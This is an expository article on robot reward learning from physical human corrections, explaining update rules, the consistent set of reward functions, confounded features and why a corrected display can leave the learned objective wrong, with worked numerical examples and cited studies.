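# Correcting a robot's displayed behavior without correcting the objective it has learned

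## Behavior, objective and correction: what is being fixed

In reward learning, a branch of robotics, a robot infers a scoring rule for its own behavior from what people do, then plans motions that score well under that rule. People may demonstrate a task, choose between two motions the robot shows them, or correct a motion that is going wrong. Correction is attractive because someone who could never write down what they want from a robot can usually still see when it is doing something else. But a correction can fix the visible behavior and leave the scoring rule wrong, and the robot then misbehaves again in a situation nobody checked.

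*Physical Interaction as Communication*, by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a robot arm carried a cup straight over a laptop to its goal. Participants took hold of the arm and guided it away. Suppose the arm goes around the laptop by itself on the next run. What has changed inside the robot?

Such a correction may not fix much. According to Losey and colleagues, the most common way for an arm to respond to touch is impedance control, in which the arm acts like a spring and damper attached to its planned path. It gives way under a hand and returns to the plan once the hand lets go. Such an arm would carry the cup over the laptop again on the next run, and the person would notice. The problem is harder to notice when a robot stores the corrected path. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) mentions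 earlier work in which a person corrects keyframes along the robot's path, and the robot moves through the corrected keyframes the next time it meets the same task. The second run looks right, but the stored path contains nothing about laptops, so if someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the arm may well carry the cup over it. This kind of change is a patch, meaning that it removes a bad behavior in the cases it covers, whether or not it changes the objective.

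A correction may instead change the scoring rule itself, in which case what the robot learns carries over to other situations. Losey and colleagues point out that if a person corrects the arm toward one table, a robot that learns a reward from the correction will also move closer to a second table. They compared the two kinds of change in a simulated version of the laptop task. One robot only bent its path in the direction of each push, and these local changes accumulated slowly. The other used the same kind of push to update its scoring rule and replan the whole motion, and after four corrections it followed the preferred path unaided.

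### Reward functions and how a robot infers them

The state of a robot arm consists of the positions and velocities of its joints. An action is a command to the motors, a trajectory is one complete motion from start to goal, and a policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. The reward function, or learned objective, is the scoring rule, which combines features and weights. A feature is a measured property of a motion, such as the length of the path or its closeness to a laptop, and a weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts.

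Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with the assumption that much of the later research shares: the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They had tasks like driving in mind, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim against another. For a trajectory $\xi$,

$$R(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \theta_1 \Phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_N \Phi_N(\xi),$$

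where $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the trajectory and $\theta_i$ is its weight. The robot searches for the trajectory with the highest $R$. A negative weight makes a feature something to avoid: in an example from Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, a person who wants dishes carried close to the table has a negative weight on height. The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state, even the output of a neural network.

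An example with invented numbers shows how changing a weight changes the path. The straight path has length 1.0, with 0.6 of it over the laptop, and the detour has length 1.3, with none of it over the laptop. Length has weight −1. If the laptop feature has weight 0, the straight path scores −1.0 and the detour −1.3, so the arm crosses the laptop. After a push, the robot lowers the laptop weight to −0.6. The straight path now scores −1.36, which is lower than the detour's −1.3, so the arm takes the detour.

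The robot had to work backward from a push to a weight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot has a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and infers the reward. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest form, in which the learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions and eliminates every candidate under which some other motion would have scored higher than the one it observed. Softer versions make such candidates less probable without eliminating them.

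A correction is weaker evidence than a demonstration, because nobody can steer all the joints of an arm into exactly the motion they have in mind. Losey and colleagues therefore treat it as only an improvement on the robot's current motion, and shift the weights toward the features the push increased. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) extends the idea to comparisons, orders and even the reward function a designer writes down, treating them all as observations about a reward that only the person has access to.

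The inference seldom has a single answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) use the term "degeneracy" for the problem that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. In an example from Dragan, an expert sensibly heads straight for the nearer of two places with high reward, and the robot has trouble inferring that the other place is valuable too.

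### The loop from learning to "fixed"

Teaching by correction runs in a loop:

1. The robot learns a reward function, or starts with one that a designer wrote.
2. It displays some behavior that this reward function produces.
3. The person corrects what looks wrong, by a push, a command or an edited scene.
4. The robot updates its reward function, its stored path or its policy, depending on how its designers built it.
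5. The person watches again, sees nothing to correct, and declares the robot fixed.

The middle steps may repeat many times. The last step needs watching because the person is inferring what the robot has learned from how it behaves. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a significant gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. It notes that people who have corrected a mistake naturally expect not to see it again, and that some methods support this expectation by updating the policy in the whole region around each intervention. These updates make the expectation safer near the corrected situation but give little assurance about situations far from it.

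In Losey and colleagues' first user study, ten people corrected an arm that learned from their pushes and an arm that only yielded to them. On a seven-point scale for how well the robot understood what they wanted, the learning arm averaged 5.1 and the yielding arm 1.7. One participant commented that the learning arm "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about." But participants found it no easier to predict than the yielding arm (4.7 against 4.9). They probably judged the learning arm's understanding fairly, since each task had only one weight to correct, but they were judging its understanding of a very small objective.

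No one can watch everything a real robot arm might do, because the arm can start from any position in a continuous range and people move the objects around it. Even toy problems are large. Huang and colleagues simulated an autonomous car on a three-lane highway with one other car, and varying the goal and the other car's position and speed produced 21,216 environments. Their method for teaching people how the autonomous car drives showed at most ten of these. In most of the 21,216, the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other car, so a person who watched a random handful would see mostly uneventful driving.

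A robot can choose the sample itself, for instance by showing "critical states", where it predicts that departing from its policy would greatly reduce its reward. Habibian and colleagues warn in their review that a few such states may not be enough to capture the policy. If the robot has learned the wrong reward, it will use that wrong reward to decide which states are critical.

Displays can also make a robot seem to have learned less than it has. In the dish example from *Here's What I've Learned*, the robot has learned where to stack the dishes and is unsure only how high to carry them. To learn about height as fast as possible, it shows one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The onlooker wrongly concludes that the robot is still unsure where to stack the dishes.

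### What agreement on the displayed cases implies

A displayed case is one in which the person sees what the robot does and can correct it, and a held-out case is one the person did not see before judging the robot fixed. A robot that behaves correctly in every displayed case may still have a reward function that differs from the person's. The difference matters whenever the two reward functions favor different motions in a held-out case.

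The invented laptop numbers contain such a case. Any laptop weight below −0.5 sends the arm around the laptop, so the corrected run looks identical whether the robot has learned −0.6 or the −6 that the person would endorse. If a lamp in the way then lengthens the detour to 2.0, the two weights lead to different paths. With −6, the straight path scores −4.6 and the arm still goes around. With −0.6, the straight path scores −1.36, which beats the detour's −2.0, and the cup passes over the laptop again. The robot had the right feature, but the push didn't move its weight far enough in the right direction. No one could have seen this from the run without the lamp.

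The gap can also be harmless. If the way around the same laptop never adds more than about a third to the length of the path, the two weights always produce the same route, and the error has no effect. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an autonomous car on an empty highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit, however it trades off efficiency against distance from other cars. That part of the objective can stay undetermined if the car only ever drives on empty highways, but it matters when the car has to merge in front of another.

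Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turn this into a definition. Take a robot that always chooses an action that is best under its own reward function $R'$, and a person with reward function $R$. The robot is exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal under $R'$ is also optimal under $R$:

$$\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R).$$

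The definition does not require the two functions to be equal. For example, multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no choices. A robot's reward can therefore differ from its owner's without being faulty. The standard is still demanding because it covers every state in the environment, including those the person never saw. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can only ask for a robot's actions cannot establish exact alignment, because an unknown policy that answers correctly in the sampled states might choose differently if asked again.

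Losey and colleagues' second study offers some evidence of the gap from a physical robot. Twelve people corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup, under two learning rules. One rule adjusted every weight after a push, and the other adjusted a single weight. Over the two tasks combined, the arm's motions fell short of the ideal by similar amounts under both rules, although the effect of the rule varied with the task. The learned weights differed more. In the harder task, where every weight started out wrong, the single-weight rule ended up clearly closer to the true objective. This evidence is only suggestive, because the executed motions include the people's own pushes, which can produce a good run whatever the robot has learned.

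Behavior can settle the matter under some conditions. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially constructed test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same states and reward. The proof assumes that the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire optimal policy in each, and that the robot is perfectly rational. None of these conditions holds for someone watching a robot arm carry a cup past a laptop.

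### Four failures that look alike

A corrected display can hide at least four different faults:

- The correction never reaches the objective: the robot gives way to the push or stores the new path, and goes on planning with its old reward.
- The correction reaches the objective but leaves several candidates standing, and the robot adopts one that fits the displayed cases and goes wrong in others.
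- The robot has no feature for what the person meant, so it attributes the correction to some other feature that changed at the same time.
- A search finds a way around the fix, as when a planner that may not cross the laptop settles on the most similar plan that the prohibition fails to cover, its nearest unblocked strategy.

All of them can produce the same clean second run past the laptop, but they call for different remedies. Further corrections in well-chosen cases can eliminate wrong candidates. The same corrections only add more stored paths if the robot stores nothing but paths, and they push the wrong weights further if it has no laptop feature. Losey and colleagues set that last problem aside by assuming that the robot has the relevant features from the start. Brown and colleagues point to newer techniques that let a robot detect when its features cannot explain a person's input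 and ask for a new feature. Forbidding the behavior outright is also difficult. Dragan, writing about orders to shut down, observes that it is hard to write down the right hard constraints, which are conditions a robot may never violate, however much reward it would gain.

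## How a push changes a robot's reward function

A push can change a robot's objective only if the robot has a rule for converting force on its joints into new weights in its reward function. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed such a rule in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. They argued that a push gives useful information about how the robot should do its task, whereas robots had traditionally treated it as a disturbance. Losey and colleagues later published a fuller derivation with more experiments, and newer methods keep much of the approach but change some of its assumptions.

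### From a push to new weights

The robot begins with weights $\hat\theta^t$ and the trajectory $\xi_r^t$ that scores best under them. At each moment when a person is pushing, it takes four steps:

1. It bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push. The bent path $\xi_h^t$ is its guess at the motion the person intends.
2. It totals each feature along the planned path and along the bent path.
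3. It moves each weight by a step size $\alpha$ times the difference between the two totals.
4. It plans a new trajectory under the new weights and follows that.

The third step is the update rule:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^t + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\right).$$

A feature's weight goes up if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned path, and down if it has less.

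A person pushes the arm at one moment, but the robot has to guess what they want for the rest of the motion. Losey and colleagues compute the bent path as $\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$, where $U_h$ is the push at the moment it happens and zero at all other times, and $\mu$ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The matrix $A$ ties each point on the path to its neighbors, so a whole stretch bends smoothly while the start and goal stay fixed. Without $A$, the push would move a single point and leave a spike in the path.

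In the invented laptop example, suppose a push bends the straight path, which has length 1.0 with 0.6 over the laptop, into one of length 1.2 with 0.3 over the laptop. The weight on length stays fixed at −1. The push reduces the length over the laptop by 0.3, so with a step size of 2 the laptop weight drops from 0 to −0.6. The arm then takes the full detour, because it scores −1.3 and the path produced by the push scores only −1.38.

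The learning then stops, because the person sees a good run and lets go. Without a push, the bent path and the planned path are the same, so the weights don't change, even if the person would endorse a laptop weight of −6. The same push would have produced a weight of −1.2 with a step size of 4, and −6 with a step size of 20. All three robots take the same detour, but how strongly each one avoids laptops depends on the step size its designers chose.

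Under impedance control, the same push leaves the weights alone. The controller sets the motor torques from the gap between the arm and its plan:

$$u_r = B_r(\dot q_r - \dot q) + K_r(q_r - q),$$

where $q$ and $\dot q$ are the actual joint positions and velocities, $q_r$ and $\dot q_r$ are the planned ones, $K_r$ is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and $B_r$ is the damping. The weights appear nowhere in the formula, so they can affect the arm only through the plan. Losey and colleagues keep this controller in their learning robot, because it makes the arm yield safely to a hand, and they let the plan change underneath it. If a designer removes the weight update, what remains is ordinary impedance control. If the robot adopts the bent path as its new plan and leaves the weights alone, it becomes the path-bending robot that fell behind in the simulated laptop task.

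The springiness also helps the teacher. Losey and colleagues had the arm replan from the start of the motion, although replanning from wherever the teacher had pushed it would have saved some computation. An arm that always replans from its current position never resists, and without resistance the teacher can't easily tell what motion the arm has planned or whether it needs another correction.

### Why the rule is a maximum a posteriori estimate

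A maximum a posteriori estimate is the most probable value of an unknown quantity, given the evidence and prior beliefs. Here, the unknown is the person's true weights $\theta$, and the evidence is the pushes. Ideally, the robot would assign a probability to every possible $\theta$, revise all of these probabilities after each push, and use them all to plan. No one can compute that fast enough while a person is holding the arm, so Losey and colleagues simplify the problem until they can derive the update rule from it.

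They begin with a model of how people push:

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r; \theta) \propto e^{R(\xi_h;\theta) - \lambda\|\xi_h - \xi_r\|^2}.$$

In this model, people tend to push toward motions that have a high reward under their own weights. They are less likely to ask for large changes, because pushing takes effort, and $\lambda$ sets how much the effort counts. To turn the expression into a probability, the robot would have to divide it by a total over every motion the person might have asked for. Losey and colleagues approximate this total with Laplace's method, which replaces a difficult integral with a bell curve around the current plan. The probability of a push then depends on how much the push improves the reward, $R(\xi_h;\theta) - R(\xi_r;\theta)$, minus the same effort term.

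The robot also needs a prior, meaning its belief before any push. Losey and colleagues use a bell curve centered on the initial weights $\hat\theta^0$, with variance $\alpha$. If the pushes are independent of one another, their log-probabilities add up. The effort term doesn't involve $\theta$ and drops out, which leaves

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \theta \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi_h^\tau) - \Phi(\xi_r^\tau)\right) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta - \hat\theta^0\|^2.$$

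The sum grows as the weights give the corrected motions more reward relative to the planned ones. The last term keeps the weights close to their initial values. Setting the gradient to zero gives the initial weights plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all feature differences so far, which is the same result as applying the update rule once per push.

In this derivation, a larger step size $\alpha$ means that the designer has less confidence in the initial weights. Without the prior, the pushes would favor infinitely large weights, because the sum grows without limit as the weights grow in the right direction. The prior keeps the answer finite, and in the laptop example it largely determines whether one push leads to −0.6 or −6.

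Because of these simplifications, the robot keeps only the most probable weights. It has no record of other weights that would explain the same pushes almost as well, and it never acts in order to find out more. Losey and colleagues measured part of the resulting loss in a simulation in which a person wanted a cup carried closer to the table. They compared their update rule with a slower method that kept a probability for each of two candidate objectives. When the simulated person pushed as the model assumes, normalized regret, a measure of the true reward lost by not behaving ideally, was 0.55 for the slower method and 0.62 for the update rule. The difference is small, but the comparison covered only two candidates because the slower method requires too much computation in larger problems. An arm with many uncertain weights could lose more by discarding the alternatives.

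### Learning from the accidental part of a push

The update rule treats every change in the bent path as intentional, but people can't control a seven-joint arm precisely enough to change only what they mean to. Someone who pulls the cup down toward the table may also tilt it, and the robot then changes its weights for both the cup's angle and its distance from the table. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and the person has to undo it with further pushes.

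The original rule is called "all-at-once" learning because one push can change every weight. In 2018 the same group introduced a "one-at-a-time" version, in which the robot finds the feature that changed most between the planned path and the path bent by the push, and updates only that feature's weight. A later push can change a different weight.

This version is based on an ideal teacher who wants to change a single weight. The teacher would push so that the features changed as they would if the robot replanned with that weight altered. The robot could compare the actual push with the ideal push for each weight and pick the closest match. Computing these ideals takes too long while the person is pushing, so Losey and colleagues assume that altering a weight mostly alters its own feature. The closest match is then the weight whose feature changed most.

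The shortcut can pick the wrong feature. If the accidental tilt is larger than the intended drop, the robot updates the weight for the cup's angle and learns nothing about the table. The size of a change is also a poor guide when features are confounded, meaning they always change together in the displayed cases. Neither version helps when the right feature is missing from the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even methods that track their uncertainty consider only which candidate objective is correct, not whether any of them is.

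Losey and colleagues first compared the all-at-once and one-at-a-time versions with simulated teachers. A point robot carried coffee across a flat world. Its objective had features for path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The true objective gave height above the table a weight of 0.5 and distance from the person a weight of 0, and the robot started with both weights at 0. When the teacher corrected perfectly, the two versions behaved identically and both learned the true weights. The researchers then added random errors to the teacher's pushes and a tendency to pull the robot toward the teacher's body. This noisy teacher had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56.

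The one-at-a-time robot needed about a third less correcting. Most of the extra work with the all-at-once robot came at the start of the task, when it wrongly learned that the person wanted the cup near their body and the teacher had to reverse this. The simulation suits the one-at-a-time version well, though, because the error was a side effect on one irrelevant feature, the kind that version filters out. Real people can make larger errors and other kinds of errors.

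### What people taught a real arm

In the first user study, the arm that learned from pushes used this update rule, and the arm that only yielded used plain impedance control. The ten participants were from the University of California, Berkeley, and all had technical backgrounds. After a practice task, they had three mistakes to correct: the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or carried it over a laptop. Each task had only one weight to correct, so the two versions of the rule were equivalent. The researchers chose the true objective themselves, showed each participant the original and desired paths, and asked them to get the desired behavior with as little pushing as possible.

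Participants pushed the learning arm with less total force and for less time than the arm under impedance control, and its motion came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each measure). They rated the learning arm 5.10 out of 7 for how little effort it required, against 1.25 for the other arm, and their ratings of its understanding showed a similar gap. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. The update rule may explain this, because the weights change in small steps but the best path can switch abruptly, as it does in the invented example once the laptop weight passes −0.5.

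Each person attempted every task twice with each arm. The second attempt with the learning arm went no better than the first, probably because the arm started each attempt with the wrong weight again. If so, the study measured how fast pushes correct a motion under way, and it did not test whether the arm could use what it had learned earlier without a person correcting it again.

The second study compared the two versions of the rule on the real arm. The reward now had three features: path length, distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In the simpler task the arm carried the cup too high and only the table weight was wrong. In the harder task it also held the cup at the wrong angle, and all the weights were wrong. Participants knew which version they were teaching and how it worked.

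Losey and colleagues measured the learned weights separately from the arm's motion. To assess the weights, they took the dot product of the learned and true weights, and they compared the ideal path with the one the final weights would produce without help. To assess the motion, they computed the regret of the path the arm had followed, including the effect of the pushes.

| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | All weights wrong |
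|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Height above the table on the path from the final weights | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the path from the final weights | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

The two versions produced about equally good executed motions and took similar force and time to correct. Participants noticed that they had less to undo with one-at-a-time learning, but they rated the two versions about the same on whether they had successfully taught the robot the task. So neither the executed motion nor the teacher's sense of success reliably showed which robot had learned the better objective.

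In the simpler task, one-at-a-time learning protected the weight that was already right but, to the researchers' surprise, did a worse job of correcting the table weight, the only one that needed fixing. A possible reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. The all-at-once robot would still have learned something about the table from such a push, while the one-at-a-time robot would have updated only the cup weight. Filtering out accidental corrections can therefore also filter out intended ones. Losey and colleagues suggest that the filter helps when a person has several things to correct, and they leave open which version is better when there is only one.

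None of these experiments changed the scene after teaching. The simulated robot moved between a fixed start and a fixed goal, and the people in both studies judged the arm on the same tasks in which they had corrected it. Even the path computed from the final weights in the second study ran through the taught scene. The dot product doesn't depend on a scene, but as Losey and colleagues define it, it can also grow because the learned weights are larger. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their 2017 paper, writing that "how and when to generalize learned objectives to new task instances remains open."

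The experiments show that pushes can move the weights in the right direction and correct the rest of the motion. There is good reason to expect some generalization, since a feature such as closeness to the laptop is still measured from the laptop after someone moves it. But this follows from how the designers wrote the reward, and the experiments don't test whether the learned weight is large enough to keep the robot away from the laptop when that requires a longer detour.

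### Corrections in sequence and the moment of stepping in

The derivation of the update rule assumes that each push is independent of the others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes a task in which this assumption misleads the robot. Two arms carry a full grocery bag toward a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag somewhere else and doesn't want it squeezed or stretched, but can hold only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm toward the intended spot deforms the bag a little, and moving the second arm restores its shape. A robot that considers the first push alone will conclude that the bag's shape is unimportant.

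The proposed remedy scores the whole sequence of $K$ corrections under each candidate $\theta$:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta^{K-i} R(\xi_h^i;\theta) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \|a_i\|^2,$$

where $\xi_h^i$ is the path after correction $i$, $a_i$ is the push, $\beta$ reduces the influence of earlier corrections and $\gamma$ sets the cost of effort. The intermediate paths count because a person won't crush the bag just to save a push later. The robot then compares this score with the highest score that any sequence of $K$ corrections could have reached under the same $\theta$. A candidate becomes more probable the closer the person's pushes come to the best that someone with that objective could have done. Finding the best possible sequence is slow, so the robot does it beforehand for a sample of candidates and looks up the answers during the task.

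Nine people tried the grocery task with two real robot arms, five times each, and the robot had to pick the right objective out of three. It succeeded 82.22% of the time when it considered the corrections as a sequence, 53.33% when it looked only at the final path, and 31.11% when it treated each correction as independent, which is no better than guessing. In some runs, the independent method initially favored the right objective but switched to a wrong one as more corrections came in. Further correction can therefore make the learned objective worse, even when the person corrects sensibly.

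The sequence's advantage over the final path depends on the task. In a simulation with 15 other participants and a single robot to steer, the two were about equally informative because people could correct nearly everything. Choosing among three listed objectives, one of which is correct, is also much easier than finding weights on a continuous scale.

People usually watch a robot for a while before correcting it, but the update rule does not use the behavior they let pass. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses evidence from both before and after the intervention, drawn from 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a pick-and-place arm. For the time after the intervention, the method ranks each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the path it replaced. For the time before, the most successful variant ranks each moment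 above the next, on the hypothesis that the behavior looks steadily worse to the person until they step in. A neural network then learns a value function that scores the robot's behavior in agreement with these rankings.

Wang tested the learned values on corrections left out of training. The two tests were to infer the person's intended goal position and to predict how soon the person would intervene. Rankings from after the intervention did well at inferring the goal. The best forecasts came from rankings from before the intervention. Their average error was 0.94 seconds in the comparison that Wang used to choose settings, compared with 1.18 seconds for the point-by-point rankings from after the intervention. Combining the two kinds of rankings worked well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were all left out of training. Shuffling the learned values in time made the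 forecasts worse for five of the six methods, which suggests that the order of events before a correction carries information.

The goal test is less independent than it looks, because the training also used the true goals as targets. A person's silence can't show how large a weight is, since a supervisor wouldn't correct any robot that takes the detour. Wang has not yet used the learned values to control a robot, and it is still unknown whether they would reduce the need for later corrections.

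## Why a corrected case leaves many objectives standing

A push that moves a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from other nearby objects. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that the same push shifts the arm relative to the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these effects could be the reason for the push, and the robot may infer the wrong one.

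### The two-scene example

The two-scene example is an invented task small enough to work through by hand. An arm carries a cup across a table with a laptop on it. The feature L is 1 if the path passes over the laptop and 0 otherwise. The feature E is 1 if the path passes over the right half of the table and 0 otherwise. Each extra unit of path adds a fixed penalty of 0.2. The person doesn't want the cup to pass over the laptop and doesn't mind which half of the table it crosses, so the true weights are −1 for L and 0 for E. The robot starts with both weights at 0.

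The person watches the arm in scene A, where the laptop is on the right. Scene B, where the laptop is on the left, is a held-out case.

| Scene | Route | L | E | Extra path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (displayed) | Straight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A (displayed) | Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B (held out) | Straight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (held out) | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At first the straight route in scene A scores 0 and the left route scores −0.2, so the arm carries the cup over the laptop. The person pushes the arm onto the left route. The push reduces both features by 1, and with a step size of 0.5 the update rule for pushes lowers both weights to −0.5. The straight route now scores −1.0 and the left route still scores −0.2, so the arm goes around the laptop unaided.

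Then someone moves the laptop to the left, creating scene B. The robot's learned objective penalizes the right half of the table, which the person's objective never did. The straight route therefore scores −0.5 and the right route −0.7, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop again. Under the true weights, the straight route scores −1.0 and the right route −0.2, so the mistake has a regret of 0.8.

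A stronger push in scene A would not have prevented this. Every push there lowers both weights by the same amount, say $s$. In scene B the straight route scores $-s$ and the right route $-s - 0.2$, so the right route scores 0.2 lower however large $s$ is. In the earlier example with the lamp, the only problem was that the laptop weight was too small, which a larger step size would have fixed. Showing scene A again doesn't help either, because the person sees nothing to correct.

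One-at-a-time learning, which updates only the feature that changed most, has to choose between two features that changed equally. If it picks L, the weights become −0.5 and 0, and the arm behaves correctly in both scenes. If it picks E, scene A looks just as good, but in scene B the straight route scores 0 and the right route −0.7. Losey and colleagues normalize their features so that changes in them are comparable, but equal changes still tie. On a real arm, some accidental variation in the push would probably break the tie.

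A push in scene B returns the weight on E to 0, which more pushes in scene A cannot do. The person moves the arm from the straight route to the right route, so L falls by 1 and E rises by 1. The update changes the weights on L and E from −0.5 each to exactly −1 and 0. A different step size would change the final weight on L, but the weight on E would still return to 0.

| Weights on L and E | How the robot got them | Scene A | Scene B |
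|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Starting point | Crosses laptop | Crosses laptop |
| −0.5, −0.5 | Push in A, both weights updated | Goes around | Crosses laptop |
| 0, −0.5 | Push in A, only E updated | Goes around | Crosses laptop |
| −0.5, 0 | Push in A, only L updated | Goes around | Goes around |
| −1, 0 | Push in A, then push in B | Goes around | Goes around |

If the person had pushed the arm only in scene B, the robot would still have learned the wrong objective. The weights would have become −0.5 and +0.5, so the robot would have favored the right half of the table. In scene A, the straight route would then have scored 0 and the left route −0.2, so the robot would have taken the straight route and carried the cup over the laptop.

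### The consistent set

The update rule keeps one pair of weights and discards the rest. To see how much a correction really settles, consider all the reward functions that agree with every correction so far, which together form the consistent set. The push in scene A shows that the person prefers the left route to the straight one. With $\theta_L$ and $\theta_E$ for the two weights, that means

$$\theta_L + \theta_E < -0.2.$$

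Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 0 and every pair is equally likely. The pairs fill a square with area 1. The correction removes only the corner near (0, 0), a triangle with two sides of 0.2 and an area of 0.02, so 98% of the pairs remain.

To act correctly in scene B, the robot needs $\theta_L < \theta_E - 0.2$. The pairs that satisfy this form a triangle with two sides of 0.8 and an area of 0.32, and all of them are in the set consistent with scene A. They make up 0.32/0.98 of that set, or about 33%. A robot that drew its weights at random from the consistent set would cross the laptop in scene B about two times out of three.

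The 98% figure depends heavily on the assumed range of the weights. If they could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the same push would eliminate nearly 60% of the pairs, but only about 40% of the remaining pairs would produce the correct behavior in scene B. A correction can therefore eliminate most of the candidates and still leave mostly bad ones.

Looking at scene A again rules out no more pairs, because every remaining pair already leads to the left route. A push also doesn't show that the new motion is the best one, since, as Wang points out, it may be only an acceptable recovery. This makes no difference with two routes, but if scene A had twenty, a push onto one would not show whether another was better.

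Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, built a learning method around the consistent set. The person gives only a direction, such as "go left," and the robot assumes that a small change in that direction would be an improvement. When the objective is a weighted sum of known features, each correction becomes one linear inequality on the weights. If $\Omega_k$ is the consistent set after $k$ corrections, then

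$$\Omega_k = \Omega_{k-1} \cap \{\theta : \langle h_k, \theta\rangle + b_k < 0\},$$

where the robot computes $h_k$ and $b_k$ from its own motion and the person's direction. Geometrically, each correction makes a flat cut through the set and discards one side. Jin and colleagues prove that the true weights always stay in the set, provided that they were in the initial range and that the person's directions are right on average.

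Each cut passes through the robot's current weights. If those weights lie near the edge of the set, the cut may remove very little, so Jin and colleagues have the robot plan with the weights at the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. Each correction then removes at least $1/r$ of the set's volume, where $r$ is the number of weights, or at least half when there are two.

However, this guarantee is stated in terms of the number of corrections, and people only correct what looks wrong. In the two-scene example, the center of the square is (−0.5, −0.5). A robot that started there would go around the laptop in scene A on its first run, so the person would never push it. Without a push, the robot would never make a cut, and it would cross the laptop in scene B.

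Jin and colleagues also tested the push-style update rule on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright. The objective had four weights, each with a true value of 0.5. At the middle of three push strengths, the rule settled on the wrong weights even though the regret and the distance from the desired motion both fell to zero. The strongest pushes also led to wrong weights, with a late jump in error that the researchers attribute to overcorrection. They conjecture that the wrong weights produce the same motion as the true ones. The pendulum always had the same starting position and goal, so the comparison doesn't test whether the wrong weights would cause trouble with other starting positions or goals.

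Jin and colleagues' method found the true weights in this pendulum task, but the simulation computed the direction of each correction from the true objective, so it kept supplying corrections however small the error became. A person would probably have stopped once the pendulum swung up as desired. Jin and colleagues report that the motion could also converge before the objective did in their user study and quadrotor experiment.

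*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same cutting works for rewards that are neural networks. A person compares two motions, and each answer makes a cut, which may be curved. Some answers remove nothing because every remaining reward function already ranks the two motions that way. A false answer is worse because it removes the person's true reward from the set, and no later answer can bring it back. A push that accidentally tilts the cup could also remove the true reward.

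To protect against mistaken answers, Xie and colleagues group the answers into batches and keep any reward function that agrees with all but a chosen fraction of a batch. This keeps the true reward in the consistent set despite a few mistakes, but it also keeps more wrong reward functions, so a designer who wants to tolerate error-prone teachers has to accept a larger set.

In the two-scene example, pushing the robot in both scenes would still leave its objective ambiguous. The pairs that produce the right behavior in both scenes fill 32% of the original square. One of them is (−0.3, 0), with which the robot would cross the laptop if the detour were two units long instead of one. More scenes can rule out such pairs, but some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data.

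### Confounded features

L and E are confounded in scene A. Both drop by 1 when the arm switches to the left route, so only the sum of their weights affects the comparison. The weight pairs (−1, 0), (−0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) all sum to −1, and each route in scene A gets the same score under all three. The robot could not tell these pairs apart even if it knew exactly how strongly the person preferred the left route.

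Confounded features are easy to overlook in a realistic task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots on comparisons between motions. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training motions approached from the front, where the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference between their positions fall together. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. A robot that maximized this reward tried to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

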